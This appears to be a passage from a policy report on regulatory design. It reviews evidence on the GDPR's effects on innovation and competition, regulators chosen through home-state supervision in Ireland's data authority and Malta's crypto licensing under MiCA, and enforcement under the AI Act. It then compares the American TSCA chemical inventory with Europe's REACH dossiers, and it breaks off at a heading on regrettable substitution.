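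These declines are relative to other places, and total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021. The comparison would also overstate Europe's loss if American funds moved money from European startups to American ones, because it would count that money twice. The 2025 study's data end in 2019, too early to show whether the effect lasted. Still, the funding gap is widest for new, data-dependent firms, as one would expect if the GDPR favored incumbents, which can pay for new products out of their profits.

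The evidence on cloud computing is weaker. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a global cloud provider. Relative to earlier trends, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American firms by 2020. Because storage fell further than computing, Demirer and colleagues inferred that data had become more expensive, and they estimated that the GDPR had raised its cost by 20%.

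Martin and von Grafenstein reject that estimate. The GDPR covers computing with personal data as well as storing it, so they see no reason why it would make storage in particular more expensive. The largest drop was among manufacturers, which stored 40% less, although software and service firms probably handle more personal data. American investment in AI also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could explain much of the gap in cloud use.

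Even when firms lose data, the remaining data can become more useful. Aridor, Che and Salz studied an advertising network in the travel industry where, by Martin and von Grafenstein's account, tracking fell by about 12.5% in the first two months under the GDPR. Before the GDPR, people who disliked tracking often used technical tricks to confuse it. For example, someone who deleted their cookies every night would have looked like a new visitor each morning. Once these people could refuse tracking, they dropped out of the data, and advertisers could follow the remaining visitors more accurately. A study that counted only the lost data would have missed both the privacy gained by those who refused and the increased value of the data on everyone else.

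### A negative balance, with privacy mostly left out

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had little effect on innovation. They reject the cloud estimate and doubt the claim about apps. They find serious flaws in a clinical trials study, which failed to account for the pandemic. Yet they conclude that the law has significantly harmed European innovation overall, relying partly on the venture capital studies and partly on surveys of German companies.

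Surveys differ widely on how much the GDPR has hindered innovation. Bitkom, a digital industry association, asks companies every year whether the GDPR stopped an innovation project or kept them from trying one in the previous year. Since 2020, the share saying yes has ranged from 56% to 100%, though companies that want lighter rules have a reason to give that answer. In 2019, ZEW, a German economic research institute, found that 35% of firms thought the GDPR had complicated innovation, while 40% saw no effect.

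ZEW's data also let researchers check what firms did. Up to 2020, the GDPR didn't reduce their total innovation, but sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms were among those that accounted for most of the shift. The effect is modest, but it is some of the more direct evidence that the law burdens small firms more. It doesn't show that Google or Facebook gained, and Martin and von Grafenstein don't discuss market structure in detail in their review.

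Few of the economic studies put a value on privacy, though Janßen and colleagues tried. They estimated that the average user would eventually lose $28.74 a year from having fewer apps and gain between $1.13 and $11.25 a year in privacy. They calculated the gain by multiplying 45 apps per person by the fall in sensitive permissions, about 0.1 per app, and by earlier estimates of what avoiding one permission is worth to a user, between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. Using their lower estimate of the harm, 17.5%, would reduce the loss to about $16 a year, much closer to the $11.25 upper estimate of the gain.

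This comparison is rough. Janßen and colleagues place little confidence in their dollar figures, and permissions are only one part of privacy. For example, the calculation leaves out the right to see and delete one's data. But other evidence also suggests that the gains in apps were small. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found that the amount of third-party tracking had changed little and that a few large companies still controlled most of it.

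### What the studies can support

Claims in public debate have often gone further than the research. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, made the loss of a third of the apps in Google's store its "fact of the week" ten days after Kollnig and Binns published their objections. The apps did disappear, but nobody has separated the GDPR's effect from that of Google's cleanup of the store. The fall in new apps is a better argument against the law, though its cause is also uncertain.

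The claim that the GDPR strengthened Google in the summer of 2018, and in advertising until the end of that year, is well supported. The studies of venture capital and German firms add good evidence that new and small companies bore more of the burden. It is still unclear whether the law has entrenched Google for longer. Johnson and colleagues stopped collecting data two years before regulators issued the first large cookie fines, and stricter enforcement could have pushed websites back toward Google or made Google's own tracking more costly.

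Johnson doesn't treat the results as a case against privacy laws. He told the trade publication AdExchanger that anyone proposing such a law should consider the likely side effects and how to reduce them, and that "you need a full accounting". For the GDPR, that would require measuring how much privacy people gained as carefully as economists have counted vendors, apps and deals.

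## Firms choosing their regulator: Ireland for data, Malta for crypto

Weak enforcement may be one reason the GDPR's early effects on websites faded. Enforcement against many of the largest technology companies depends mainly on the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), because Google, Meta, TikTok and others have their European headquarters in Ireland. EU crypto law uses a similar arrangement, and several large exchanges have chosen Malta.

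Both laws rely on home-state supervision, in which one member state's authority supervises a firm for the whole EU. The firm then deals with one regulator instead of 27, which saves work for both the firm and the regulators. But a firm can choose its regulator by choosing where to put its European office, and it may prefer a lenient one.

### One regulator for 27 countries

Under the GDPR's version, known as the one-stop shop, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases (Zhou, 2025, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*). If someone in Vienna complains about Instagram, for example, the Austrian authority sends the complaint to the DPC, which investigates and drafts a decision. Other countries' authorities can object. If they and the DPC can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the heads of the national authorities,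 makes a binding decision.

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since December 30, 2024, gives other countries less say. An exchange or broker licensed by one national authority can sell its services throughout the EU, an arrangement called "passporting". The home authority notifies the other countries, but they have no vote on the license. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, receives reports on the largest crypto firms but doesn't supervise them.

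Both laws give the host country poor incentives. Suppose lax supervision of one firm costs people in the EU €1 billion a year, spread evenly over a population of about 450 million. Ireland, with about 1.2% of that population, would bear €12 million, and Malta a little over €1 million. If the firm brings its host €50 million a year in wages, taxes and fees, either country gains more from hosting the firm than it loses from lax supervision. Germany, with almost a fifth of the population, would bear more than €180 million and have good reason to be strict.

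A firm's choice of regulator can matter even when the regulator isn't corrupt. EU law makes data protection authorities independent, but governments set their budgets, and an authority with too few investigators is lenient in practice.

The GDPR limits a company's choice of regulator, since its main establishment is meant to be where it actually makes decisions about personal data, but outsiders find this hard to check. Amazon has had its European headquarters in Luxembourg since 2003, but Zhou cites reports that managers in Seattle had given themselves the power to approve requests for access to the Luxembourg unit's data.

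### Ireland's caseload and fines

Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, long before the GDPR. Ireland's low corporate tax probably attracted them more than its privacy regulator did. Ireland is therefore poor evidence that firms move to escape privacy law, though its experience does help show how a small country copes with supervising them.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), many people used AI to make their complaints, which made the files longer and more complex. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report* counts 87 formal inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border, and 10 final decisions during the year. At that pace, the DPC would need more than eight years to finish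 the open inquiries, even if it started no new ones.

Individual cases have taken years. The DPC opened an inquiry into Meta in April 2019 and finished it in September 2024, with a €91 million fine. In September 2026 it fined Google more than €400 million over complaints dating back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). By then Google had already changed several of the ways it handles users' data.

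McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the Irish data regulator's fines from May 2018 to the end of 2025 at €4.04 billion. Almost all of the 2025 amount came from a single €530 million fine against TikTok, which has appealed. The Google fine brings the total to about €4.5 billion, but companies have paid barely €20 million of it, or less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay, and a company that can delay payment for years has less to fear from a fine than the amount suggests.

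The European Data Protection Board has overruled Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) several times and pushed it to be stricter. In one case, Meta had rewritten the terms of service for Facebook and Instagram shortly before the GDPR began to apply. Meta argued that users who accepted the terms had entered a contract that included personalized ads, and that it didn't need their consent because it needed their data to fulfill the contract. The DPC accepted this argument in its draft decision. Other authorities objected that it would reduce the GDPR to "a pro forma instrument", and the Board agreed with them. In January 2023 the DPC fined Meta €390 million.

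The Board also intervened over the size of fines. The DPC had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for not telling people clearly how it used their data, but after the Board's decision in 2021 it fined the company €225 million. In 2023 the DPC wanted to order Facebook to stop sending European data to the United States, without fining it for the earlier transfers. The Board insisted on a fine, and the DPC set it at €1.2 billion. The fines in these three cases come to about €1.8 billion, or 45% of the DPC's total through 2025, so that total can't show how strict the DPC would be without the Board.

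The DPC has a reasonable defense against the charge of leniency. The Irish government gave it an extra €1.6 million for 2020, less than a third of what it had requested. Other authorities sometimes took months to send it complaint files, and companies have increasingly taken it to court over cross-border inquiries. Counting fines can also mislead, because a case against a small business takes far less work than one against Meta. Zhou notes that Ireland was one of seven countries that each imposed fewer than ten fines between May 2018 and May 2021, while German authorities imposed 606. No other authority objected when the DPC proposed its TikTok decision in 2025.

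The DPC's budget explains only part of its record, though. The government that kept the DPC short of money also gained from the companies' presence. And a lack of money doesn't explain why the DPC accepted Meta's contract argument, because that decision was a legal judgment.

The CNIL could fine Google and Facebook over cookies without going through the one-stop shop, and did so within a year of the end of its grace period for websites. But proving that a reject button is missing is much easier than untangling a company's data practices, so home-state supervision probably explains only some of the difference in speed.

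EU legislators have tried to make the one-stop shop faster without replacing it. The Commission proposed new procedural rules in July 2023, and the EU adopted them in November 2025 as Regulation 2025/2518, which will apply from April 2027. The lead authority will have to send the others an early summary of the key issues, so that they can disagree before it has spent years on a case. It will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Even 27 months would be much shorter than the five years the DPC spent on its 2019 Meta inquiry. But the regulation provides no money for more investigators, and the home authority will still lead.

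### Malta and the crypto passport

Malta courted crypto firms before the EU had common rules for them. In an interview with BusinessNow.mt, Christopher Buttigieg, the head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), recalled that in 2017 the government wanted the technology to become "another pillar of the economy". The MFSA persuaded the government to regulate the sector as well, and Malta passed a law within a year. The law had some effect, since more than 180 companies had registered in Malta but only 13 got a license once licensing began in 2020.

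MiCA made a Maltese license far more valuable by giving its holder access to the whole EU market. Four companies held one by July 10, 2025, including the large exchanges OKX and Crypto.com, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025). That day, ESMA published a review of how the MFSA had licensed and begun to supervise one unnamed crypto firm.

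ESMA's reviewers found that the MFSA fully met expectations on resources and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on licensing. The MFSA had granted the license while "material issues" remained in the firm's business plan, governance, conflicts of interest, computer systems and controls against money laundering. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the reviewers could not see why the MFSA hadn't used the licensing process to make the firm fix its main deficiencies.

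In June 2025 a senior regulatory official asked how such a small country could approve so many licenses so quickly with so few staff, according to a Reuters report quoted in CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. ESMA concluded that the MFSA had enough staff and expertise. Competition for firms is therefore a more plausible explanation than understaffing, since an applicant that Malta delays can apply elsewhere in the EU. The review doesn't prove this, and it covered only one license. ESMA also advised every other national authority to watch for the same weaknesses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025).

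The MFSA welcomed the review and said it supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction. Buttigieg promised to carry out ESMA's recommendations by the end of September 2025 and said they would make Malta stronger "both in attracting companies and in carrying out day-to-day supervision". Those two aims can conflict, even if the supervisors are skilled and honest. But Maltese authorities have penalized at least one of the large exchanges. In April 2025 Malta's financial intelligence unit fined OKX's European company $1.2 million for violations dating back to 2023.

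Regulators in larger countries were less reassured. The president of the AMF, France's financial markets regulator, said that crypto companies were looking for countries with lenient standards and warned that France might try to block some firms licensed elsewhere, according to Reuters' *France aims to restrict crypto license 'passporting' in EU regulatory showdown* (2025). The AMF, Austria's FMA and Italy's Consob accept in *European crypto-asset markets' framework* that a firm may legitimately serve Europe from one country, but say that this risks encouraging supervisors to compete. They want ESMA to license and supervise the largest crypto firms directly. France would also like to host these firms, so it isn't neutral, but all three authorities were offering to give up some of their own powers.

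The three authorities also described a way to avoid much of MiCA. Some international groups get a European license for a broker that only passes customers' orders to a trading platform outside the EU. European supervisors then can't see data on those trades, and customers may lose MiCA's protections against market abuse.

FTX, a crypto exchange founded in 2019, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021, less than a year after the Bahamas brought in a law for crypto exchanges. Its main platform served customers in much of the world, but not in the United States. The Bahamian regulator shared no rulebook with regulators elsewhere, and no foreign authority could overrule it the way the European Data Protection Board can overrule Ireland's data regulator. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, much of it secretly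 passed to a trading firm that FTX's founder also owned. Almost all the customers lived outside the Bahamas. A deliberate fraud might have fooled a stricter regulator too, so FTX's location doesn't fully explain the losses.

The EU is now deciding how much crypto supervision to centralize. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making ESMA the direct supervisor of all licensed crypto firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025). Under the Council's narrower position of October 9, 2026, only the most significant cross-border firms would move to ESMA immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, puts their number at an estimated 10 to 15 and notes that national authorities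 could still pause most of ESMA's decisions about them.

The European Parliament's economic committee has also voted 38 to 8 for ESMA to supervise only significant crypto firms, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the final law. Even this narrow version could cover most of the market, because the ten largest platforms handle about 90% of crypto trading. Smaller firms would still be able to choose their supervisor, and firms near the threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

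### Central and national supervision in the AI Act

The AI Act already gives the Commission sole power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. So a developer can't get a more lenient supervisor for its model by moving from Paris to Dublin.

Zhou expects central supervision by the AI Office to prevent the inconsistency seen under the GDPR. But it also removes a safeguard, because other countries' authorities can use the European Data Protection Board to correct a weak Irish decision under the GDPR but can't override the AI Office. If the AI Office is understaffed or gives in to political pressure, supervision will be weak across the whole EU.

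National authorities enforce most of the Act's other duties, including those for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. These authorities are likely to vary in quality. Spain has set up a single authority, while Finland has proposed dividing the work among ten existing ones. But the Act has no one-stop shop for these duties. If an Irish company's screening software breaks the rules in Germany, the German authority can act there without waiting for Ireland. A lenient home authority therefore helps a company less than it does under the GDPR, though the company may have to deal with several regulators.

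Certification is more exposed to this kind of shopping around. Some high-risk AI systems, mainly in biometrics and in products such as medical devices, need a certificate from an outside body before they go on sale. Each country approves its own certifiers, but a developer can generally use one from any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. If one country approves careless certifiers, developers in other countries can use them too.

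The part of AI supervision most open to this failure is data protection, which the GDPR covers rather than the AI Act. Developers that train models on personal data must also comply with the GDPR, and its one-stop shop still applies to them. According to the Maples Group, the DPC opened inquiries in 2025 into how X used Europeans' data to train AI models, and it has continued to question LinkedIn, Meta and OpenAI about their use of personal data. The AI Office can check whether these companies' models meet the AI Act, but the DPC will usually lead in deciding whether the companies were allowed to use the data.

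## Chemical registers in the United States and Europe

Governments were registering chemicals long before anyone proposed registering AI models. The United States began compiling its list in the 1970s, and the European Union adopted a much more demanding system in 2006. Both wanted to know which chemicals were on the market and which of those were dangerous.

A register is useful only if officials can act on its entries. That depends on who checks them, what happens when an entry is poor, and whether the law exempts products already on sale. It also depends on whether the trigger for heavier duties, usually the quantity a company makes, is closely related to danger. The American law failed mainly because it exempted chemicals already on sale. Europe avoided that mistake but accepted many poor entries.

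### The American inventory

President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in October 1976. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals, while other laws cover pesticides, drugs and food additives. Nobody knew then how many chemicals American companies were making, so companies sent the EPA the names of those they already made or imported. The agency compiled these into the TSCA Inventory. Its staff had to develop procedures for naming and identifying more than 60,000 chemicals, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*.

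Every chemical on this first list could stay on sale without a review, and its maker didn't have to supply safety data. Exempting what already exists when a rule takes effect is called grandfathering. In 1994 the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, put the inventory at about 72,000 substances. Some 62,000 of them, or 86%, had been in commerce before the EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979.

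A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing it, and describe its molecular structure and expected uses. It didn't have to test the chemical first, and the EPA once estimated that only about 15% of these notices contained any health or safety test data. EPA staff often had to judge a chemical by comparing it with similar ones they knew more about. If they raised no objection in time, the company could begin production.

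According to the EPA's *What is the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory?*, a company sent a second notice within 30 days of starting to produce a new chemical, and the chemical became an "existing" one as soon as the agency received the notice. A chemical that the EPA had reviewed for one small use could later spread to many larger ones. The agency could require manufacturers to report such changes, but GAO found that it hadn't done so by the end of fiscal year 1983.

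### Why older chemicals had the advantage

A rule meant to keep dangerous chemicals off the market can protect those already on sale from safer competitors. Suppose a factory cleans metal parts with an old solvent that may cause cancer, and a small company invents a safer one. The small company must prepare a notice, wait three months and perhaps pay for tests or accept limits on use. If that costs $200,000, it has to charge more to recover the money, while the old solvent's maker has no such cost. More careful screening of new chemicals would increase the old solvent's advantage.

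The EPA could order tests on an old chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose a risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed. Often it needed the tests to find out whether there was a risk. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005) reported GAO's finding that, almost 30 years after the law passed, the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 grandfathered chemicals and had reviewed about 2% of them internally.

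The evidence that screening kept better chemicals off the market is much weaker than the evidence that old chemicals escaped scrutiny. By September 1983, companies had begun making only 37% of the 3,012 new chemicals in GAO's count. But GAO observed that most new chemicals have little commercial success, so companies may have dropped many of them for ordinary business reasons. The cost of a notice was probably modest, since so few tests were required.

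Congress had a practical reason for the exemption. The EPA would have needed almost 250 years to review the first inventory at a rate of one chemical every working day. That workload was a reason to start with the chemicals that people encounter most, but the 1976 act set no schedule for reviewing the old chemicals.

### The asbestos ruling

The EPA had strong grounds to ban asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fiber that decades of evidence had linked to lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The agency spent ten years preparing a rule, and in 1989 it ordered companies to phase out almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

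The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But TSCA allowed the EPA to act only against an "unreasonable risk", and only with the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The judges took this to mean that the EPA had to start with the mildest measure, such as a warning label, and show why each one short of a ban wouldn't be enough. The agency had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing. The judges also faulted it for not examining whether the substitutes for asbestos were safe. They calculated that, for three products, the ban would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

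Some of these criticisms were fair, especially the one about substitutes. But the standard would have been very hard to meet for any widely used chemical. If a chemical has 30 uses and the law lists six measures milder than a ban, the EPA might need to make 180 comparisons before it could ban every use. A manufacturer could challenge any of them in court.

Although the EPA could have tried again with a better analysis, it never again sought to ban a chemical under the original act, according to Rothschild (2024), who writes that the law was long considered "a dead letter". Before the 2016 reform, the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* counted about 82,000 chemicals on the inventory and only five that the agency had restricted under TSCA. Other laws on air, water and workplaces also limited exposure to some chemicals, but 40 years of registration had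 produced very little action under the law that created the register.

### The reform of 2016 and the backlog

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure, and it cannot consider costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. It can order tests more quickly. It must also reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts, which moved the system from registration toward licensing.

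The reform also ended the permanent exemption for old chemicals. By the end of 2019 the EPA had to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation, and it had at most three and a half years to finish each evaluation. The agency had asked companies which chemicals they had recently made or imported, and in 2019 it listed about 40,000 as active. At 20 every three and a half years, evaluating all of them would take about 7,000 years. Most don't need a full evaluation, but at that pace what the law achieves depends largely on which chemicals the EPA reviews first.

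The EPA has struggled to maintain even that pace, and finished none of those 20 evaluations by the legal deadline. But it did use its new powers in March 2024 to ban chrysotile asbestos, the only type that American companies still imported, almost 35 years after its first attempt. Its reviews of new chemicals have often run far past 90 days. The disadvantage for a company with a safer product may have grown since 2016, because the EPA now examines new chemicals more strictly while most old ones still await review.

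In June 2026 the EPA was trying to speed up its overdue reviews of existing chemicals. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) describes an internal video about the new approach, which a watchdog group says sacrifices safety for speed. The Senate was also considering an overhaul of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), and more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged it not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) calls a sea change. Their victory probably makes a looser law less likely.

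### "No data, no market"

Europe had a similar problem in the 1990s. About 100,000 chemicals that were on sale before 1981 were largely exempt from testing. The EU responded with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals that took effect in 2007. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company may sell a substance in the EU only after registering it and supplying the information needed for safe use, according to the BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute. Companies send this information in a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki.

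REACH gave existing chemicals extra time instead of an exemption. Companies had to register substances they made or imported in quantities of 1,000 tonnes or more a year by 2010, 100 tonnes or more by 2013, and 1 tonne or more by 2018. They had to register the most harmful known substances, such as carcinogens, by 2010 if they made or imported at least 1 tonne a year.

The data a company must submit depend on how much of the substance it makes or imports each year. Each higher tonnage band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

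| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data due |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties; basic tests for irritation, allergy, genetic damage and poisoning; short-term tests on water fleas and algae. Many older substances of low concern need only the physical and chemical data |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study; a screening test for effects on reproduction; more tests for genetic damage; a short-term fish test; a safety assessment of the substance's uses |
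| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study; a study of harm to the fetus; long-term tests on aquatic life; a test of whether the substance builds up in animals |
| 1,000 or more | A fuller study of fertility and offspring; a fetal study in a second species; further long-term environmental tests |

A company can leave out a test if, for example, it shows that people are hardly exposed to the substance, or if it uses data from a chemically similar substance, a method called read-across. The EU allowed such exceptions partly to reduce animal testing. The exceptions also make dossiers harder to check, because an official has to assess an argument instead of confirming that a test exists.

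### 99 tonnes and 101 tonnes

Suppose a company sells 99 tonnes of a coating additive each year at €4,000 a tonne, and a customer asks for 2 more tonnes. The order would bring in €8,000, but it would also move the company into the next band, which requires new studies that might cost €400,000. The company will probably refuse the order unless it expects sales to grow a great deal. It would have to find out whether the additive harms a developing fetus only if it sold 101 tonnes, even though the additive is equally toxic at either quantity and 2% more of it hardly changes anyone's exposure.

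The bands apply to each company separately, so they can also miss substances that many companies sell. A single company selling 101 tonnes of the additive a year would have to provide all the studies required at 100 tonnes. If four companies each sold 99 tonnes, none of them would have to provide those studies, even though Europeans would be using 396 tonnes a year.

Legislators chose tonnage because it is easy to measure and gives some indication of exposure, but it gives almost no indication of toxicity. REACH partly corrects for this through the early deadline for known carcinogens and ECHA's evaluation program, which can require more data on a suspicious substance in any band. In the 1980s the EPA planned something similar for its own reporting rules. GAO describes a proposal to exempt chemicals made in amounts below 10,000 pounds a year at a site, unless they had already caused concern.

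These corrections work best for dangers somebody already suspects. The rules require few tests for low-volume chemicals, so an unknown hazard may go undetected. Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness.

Registration also costs small firms more per tonne sold. Companies that register the same substance share the cost of the tests, and if they can't agree on how to divide it, REACH requires an equal split. If ten companies in the 10-to-100-tonne band split €300,000 equally, each pays €30,000, which is about €2,700 a tonne for a company selling 11 tonnes and about €330 for one selling 90. ECHA charges small companies lower fees, but the tests usually cost far more than the fee.

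The bands reduce the requirements for companies that sell very little, and the smallest quantities had the latest deadline. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) says the agency expected the 2018 deadline to bring its largest wave of dossiers, many from small and medium-sized firms with no experience of the process. Some firms may have stopped selling a substance to avoid the cost of registering it, which would leave more of the market to larger competitors.

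### What German reviewers found in the dossiers

Germany's environment agency commissioned the BfR to check whether the dossiers contained the required data. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) assessed 1,814 dossiers for substances in the top band (1,000 tonnes or more) on eight topics, including genetic damage, effects on reproduction and harm to aquatic life. In 58% of the dossiers, information on at least one topic did not meet the requirements. Another 42% were too complex to judge, and one dossier met the requirements on every topic.

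That last figure makes the dossiers look worse than they were, because each one had to pass on all eight topics. If a dossier had an independent 80% chance of passing on each topic, it would have only about a 17% chance of passing on all of them. Most of the deficient dossiers fell short on only one or two topics. But some of the faults were basic. Companies had often tested a material that didn't match the substance they were registering, or hadn't followed the official test guidelines.

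Many of the undecided cases involved read-across or a reason for skipping a test, so the BfR examined these more closely. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) reported that between 12% and 61% of the entries, depending on the topic, lacked essential information or needed correction.

Dossiers in the next band down, from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, also had many gaps. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 of them and examined a random sample of 500 in more depth. On average, 45% of entries per topic met the requirements, 24% did not and 31% remained undecided. At least 46% of the dossiers were deficient on one or more topics. Effects on reproduction were especially hard to judge, with 76% of entries undecided.

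Companies relied heavily on exceptions. Across all 2,053 dossiers, only 12% of entries used standard tests on the registered substance itself, while 57% relied on a substitute for testing or a reason to omit it. Companies weren't necessarily evading the rules. In the sample, 61% of the read-across cases met the formal criteria, and a good comparison with a similar chemical can save money and spare animals. But the reviewers mainly checked for a justification and an acceptable study, not whether the scientific argument was right, so they may have passed some weak entries and left some sound ones undecided.

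### What happens to a bad dossier

Deficient dossiers got through because ECHA checks only that a dossier is complete when it arrives. Under REACH, this step doesn't cover the quality of the data. If the dossier is complete, the company gets a registration number and can sell the substance. The agency does a closer review, called a compliance check, only later, if at all.

At first, REACH required ECHA to check 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The EU raised the target to 20% in 2019, and by the end of 2023 the agency had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of the full ones, according to JD Supra. For substances of at least 100 tonnes, it had checked about 30%.

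The checks usually find something missing. By the end of 2013, 69% of the dossiers ECHA had evaluated were non-compliant, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. In 2016, 183 new checks led to 168 requests for more information, and in 2025, 214 checks led to 208. Early checks included some dossiers chosen at random, but by 2023 ECHA was focusing on those that seemed likely to have gaps. The later figures therefore suggest that ECHA has become good at finding bad dossiers, not that dossiers have got worse. They can't show how common bad dossiers are.

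When ECHA finds a gap in a company's dossier, it orders the company to fill it and sets a deadline, often years away if the work involves animal tests. The substance normally stays on sale in the meantime. The agency can't fine companies, so it refers those that don't comply to national authorities. In 2018 ECHA said that a large majority of companies corrected their dossiers after such an order, according to CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018). Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency received 241 replies to its requests in 2025 and judged 70% of them sufficient. ECHA asked member states to act on the rest.

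This gives companies a reason to wait. Suppose a company omits a study that costs €100,000. If it has a one in five chance of being checked, and a check leads only to an order to do the study, the expected cost of omitting it is €20,000. A national fine could change the calculation, but only if the company thought one likely.

Dossiers can also become outdated. A company must update its registration when it learns of a new hazard or its tonnage changes. But according to the Food Packaging Forum, ECHA cited a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for doing this and 18% were breaking the rule. Companies that share a registration have little reason to keep paying for updates once they have their registration numbers.

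Some importers don't register at all. Inspectors in a targeted EU project found no registration for one in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). This share can't be applied to all imports, but it shows that a company can sell in Europe without submitting data if nobody stops it at the border.

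### What Europe gained

Despite these gaps, REACH has produced far more information than TSCA did. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, and anyone can look up much of the hazard data online. In the German review's sample of 500 dossiers, 45% of about 4,000 entries met the requirements, so roughly 1,800 entries had usable data on questions such as whether a chemical damages genes or harms fish. Under the original TSCA, makers of grandfathered chemicals did not have to provide such data unless the EPA could justify requiring it. Some of the European studies were already in company files before REACH, but officials usually couldn't see them.

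Authorities use the dossiers to find substances that may need stricter control. The Commission has reported 11 new restrictions on hazardous substances since 2022, with 6 more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). That compares well with the five chemicals restricted under TSCA in four decades.

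Not every restriction resulted from the register, though. When the EU restricted microplastics in 2023, for example, it had to rely on other evidence, because companies don't have to register polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. Registration data probably matter most for substances that outside scientists haven't studied and that officials might otherwise have overlooked.

Dossiers also seem to be improving. ECHA's report on 2021 to 2025 found that registrations and compliance checks had improved, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Five years on* (2026), though many substances still await a full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) says the same report still lists poor data and late updates among the main problems. Unlike the German reviewers, ECHA was partly assessing its own work, but it had little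 reason to invent those problems.

### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH. It considered requiring registration for some polymers and more data on substances sold in small quantities. It also discussed letting registrations expire after ten years, which would have given companies a stronger reason to keep their dossiers up to date.

After several delays, the Commission drafted a proposal in September 2025, but its review board rejected it that month. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Roswall said companies needed legal certainty. AFP's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules* also mentions high energy costs and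 competition from Asia, and reports that Germany's chancellor had pressed Brussels to soften its environmental rules.

The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes without a new law. It could use this power to require more data on substances in the low-tonnage bands, but polymer registration and changes to the registration procedure appear to be ruled out. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes another possible change, a safety margin for people's exposure to several chemicals at once. REACH mostly assesses each substance on its own, so a company can show its product is safe at a given dose even though people also absorb similar chemicals from other products.

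## Banned chemicals and their close substitutes

When officials restrict a dangerous chemical, the companies that used it still need something to line cans or print receipts, so the effect on safety depends on what they use instead. One of the most common complaints about chemical bans is regrettable substitution, in which the replacement carries similar risks.

### Why the nearest relative wins

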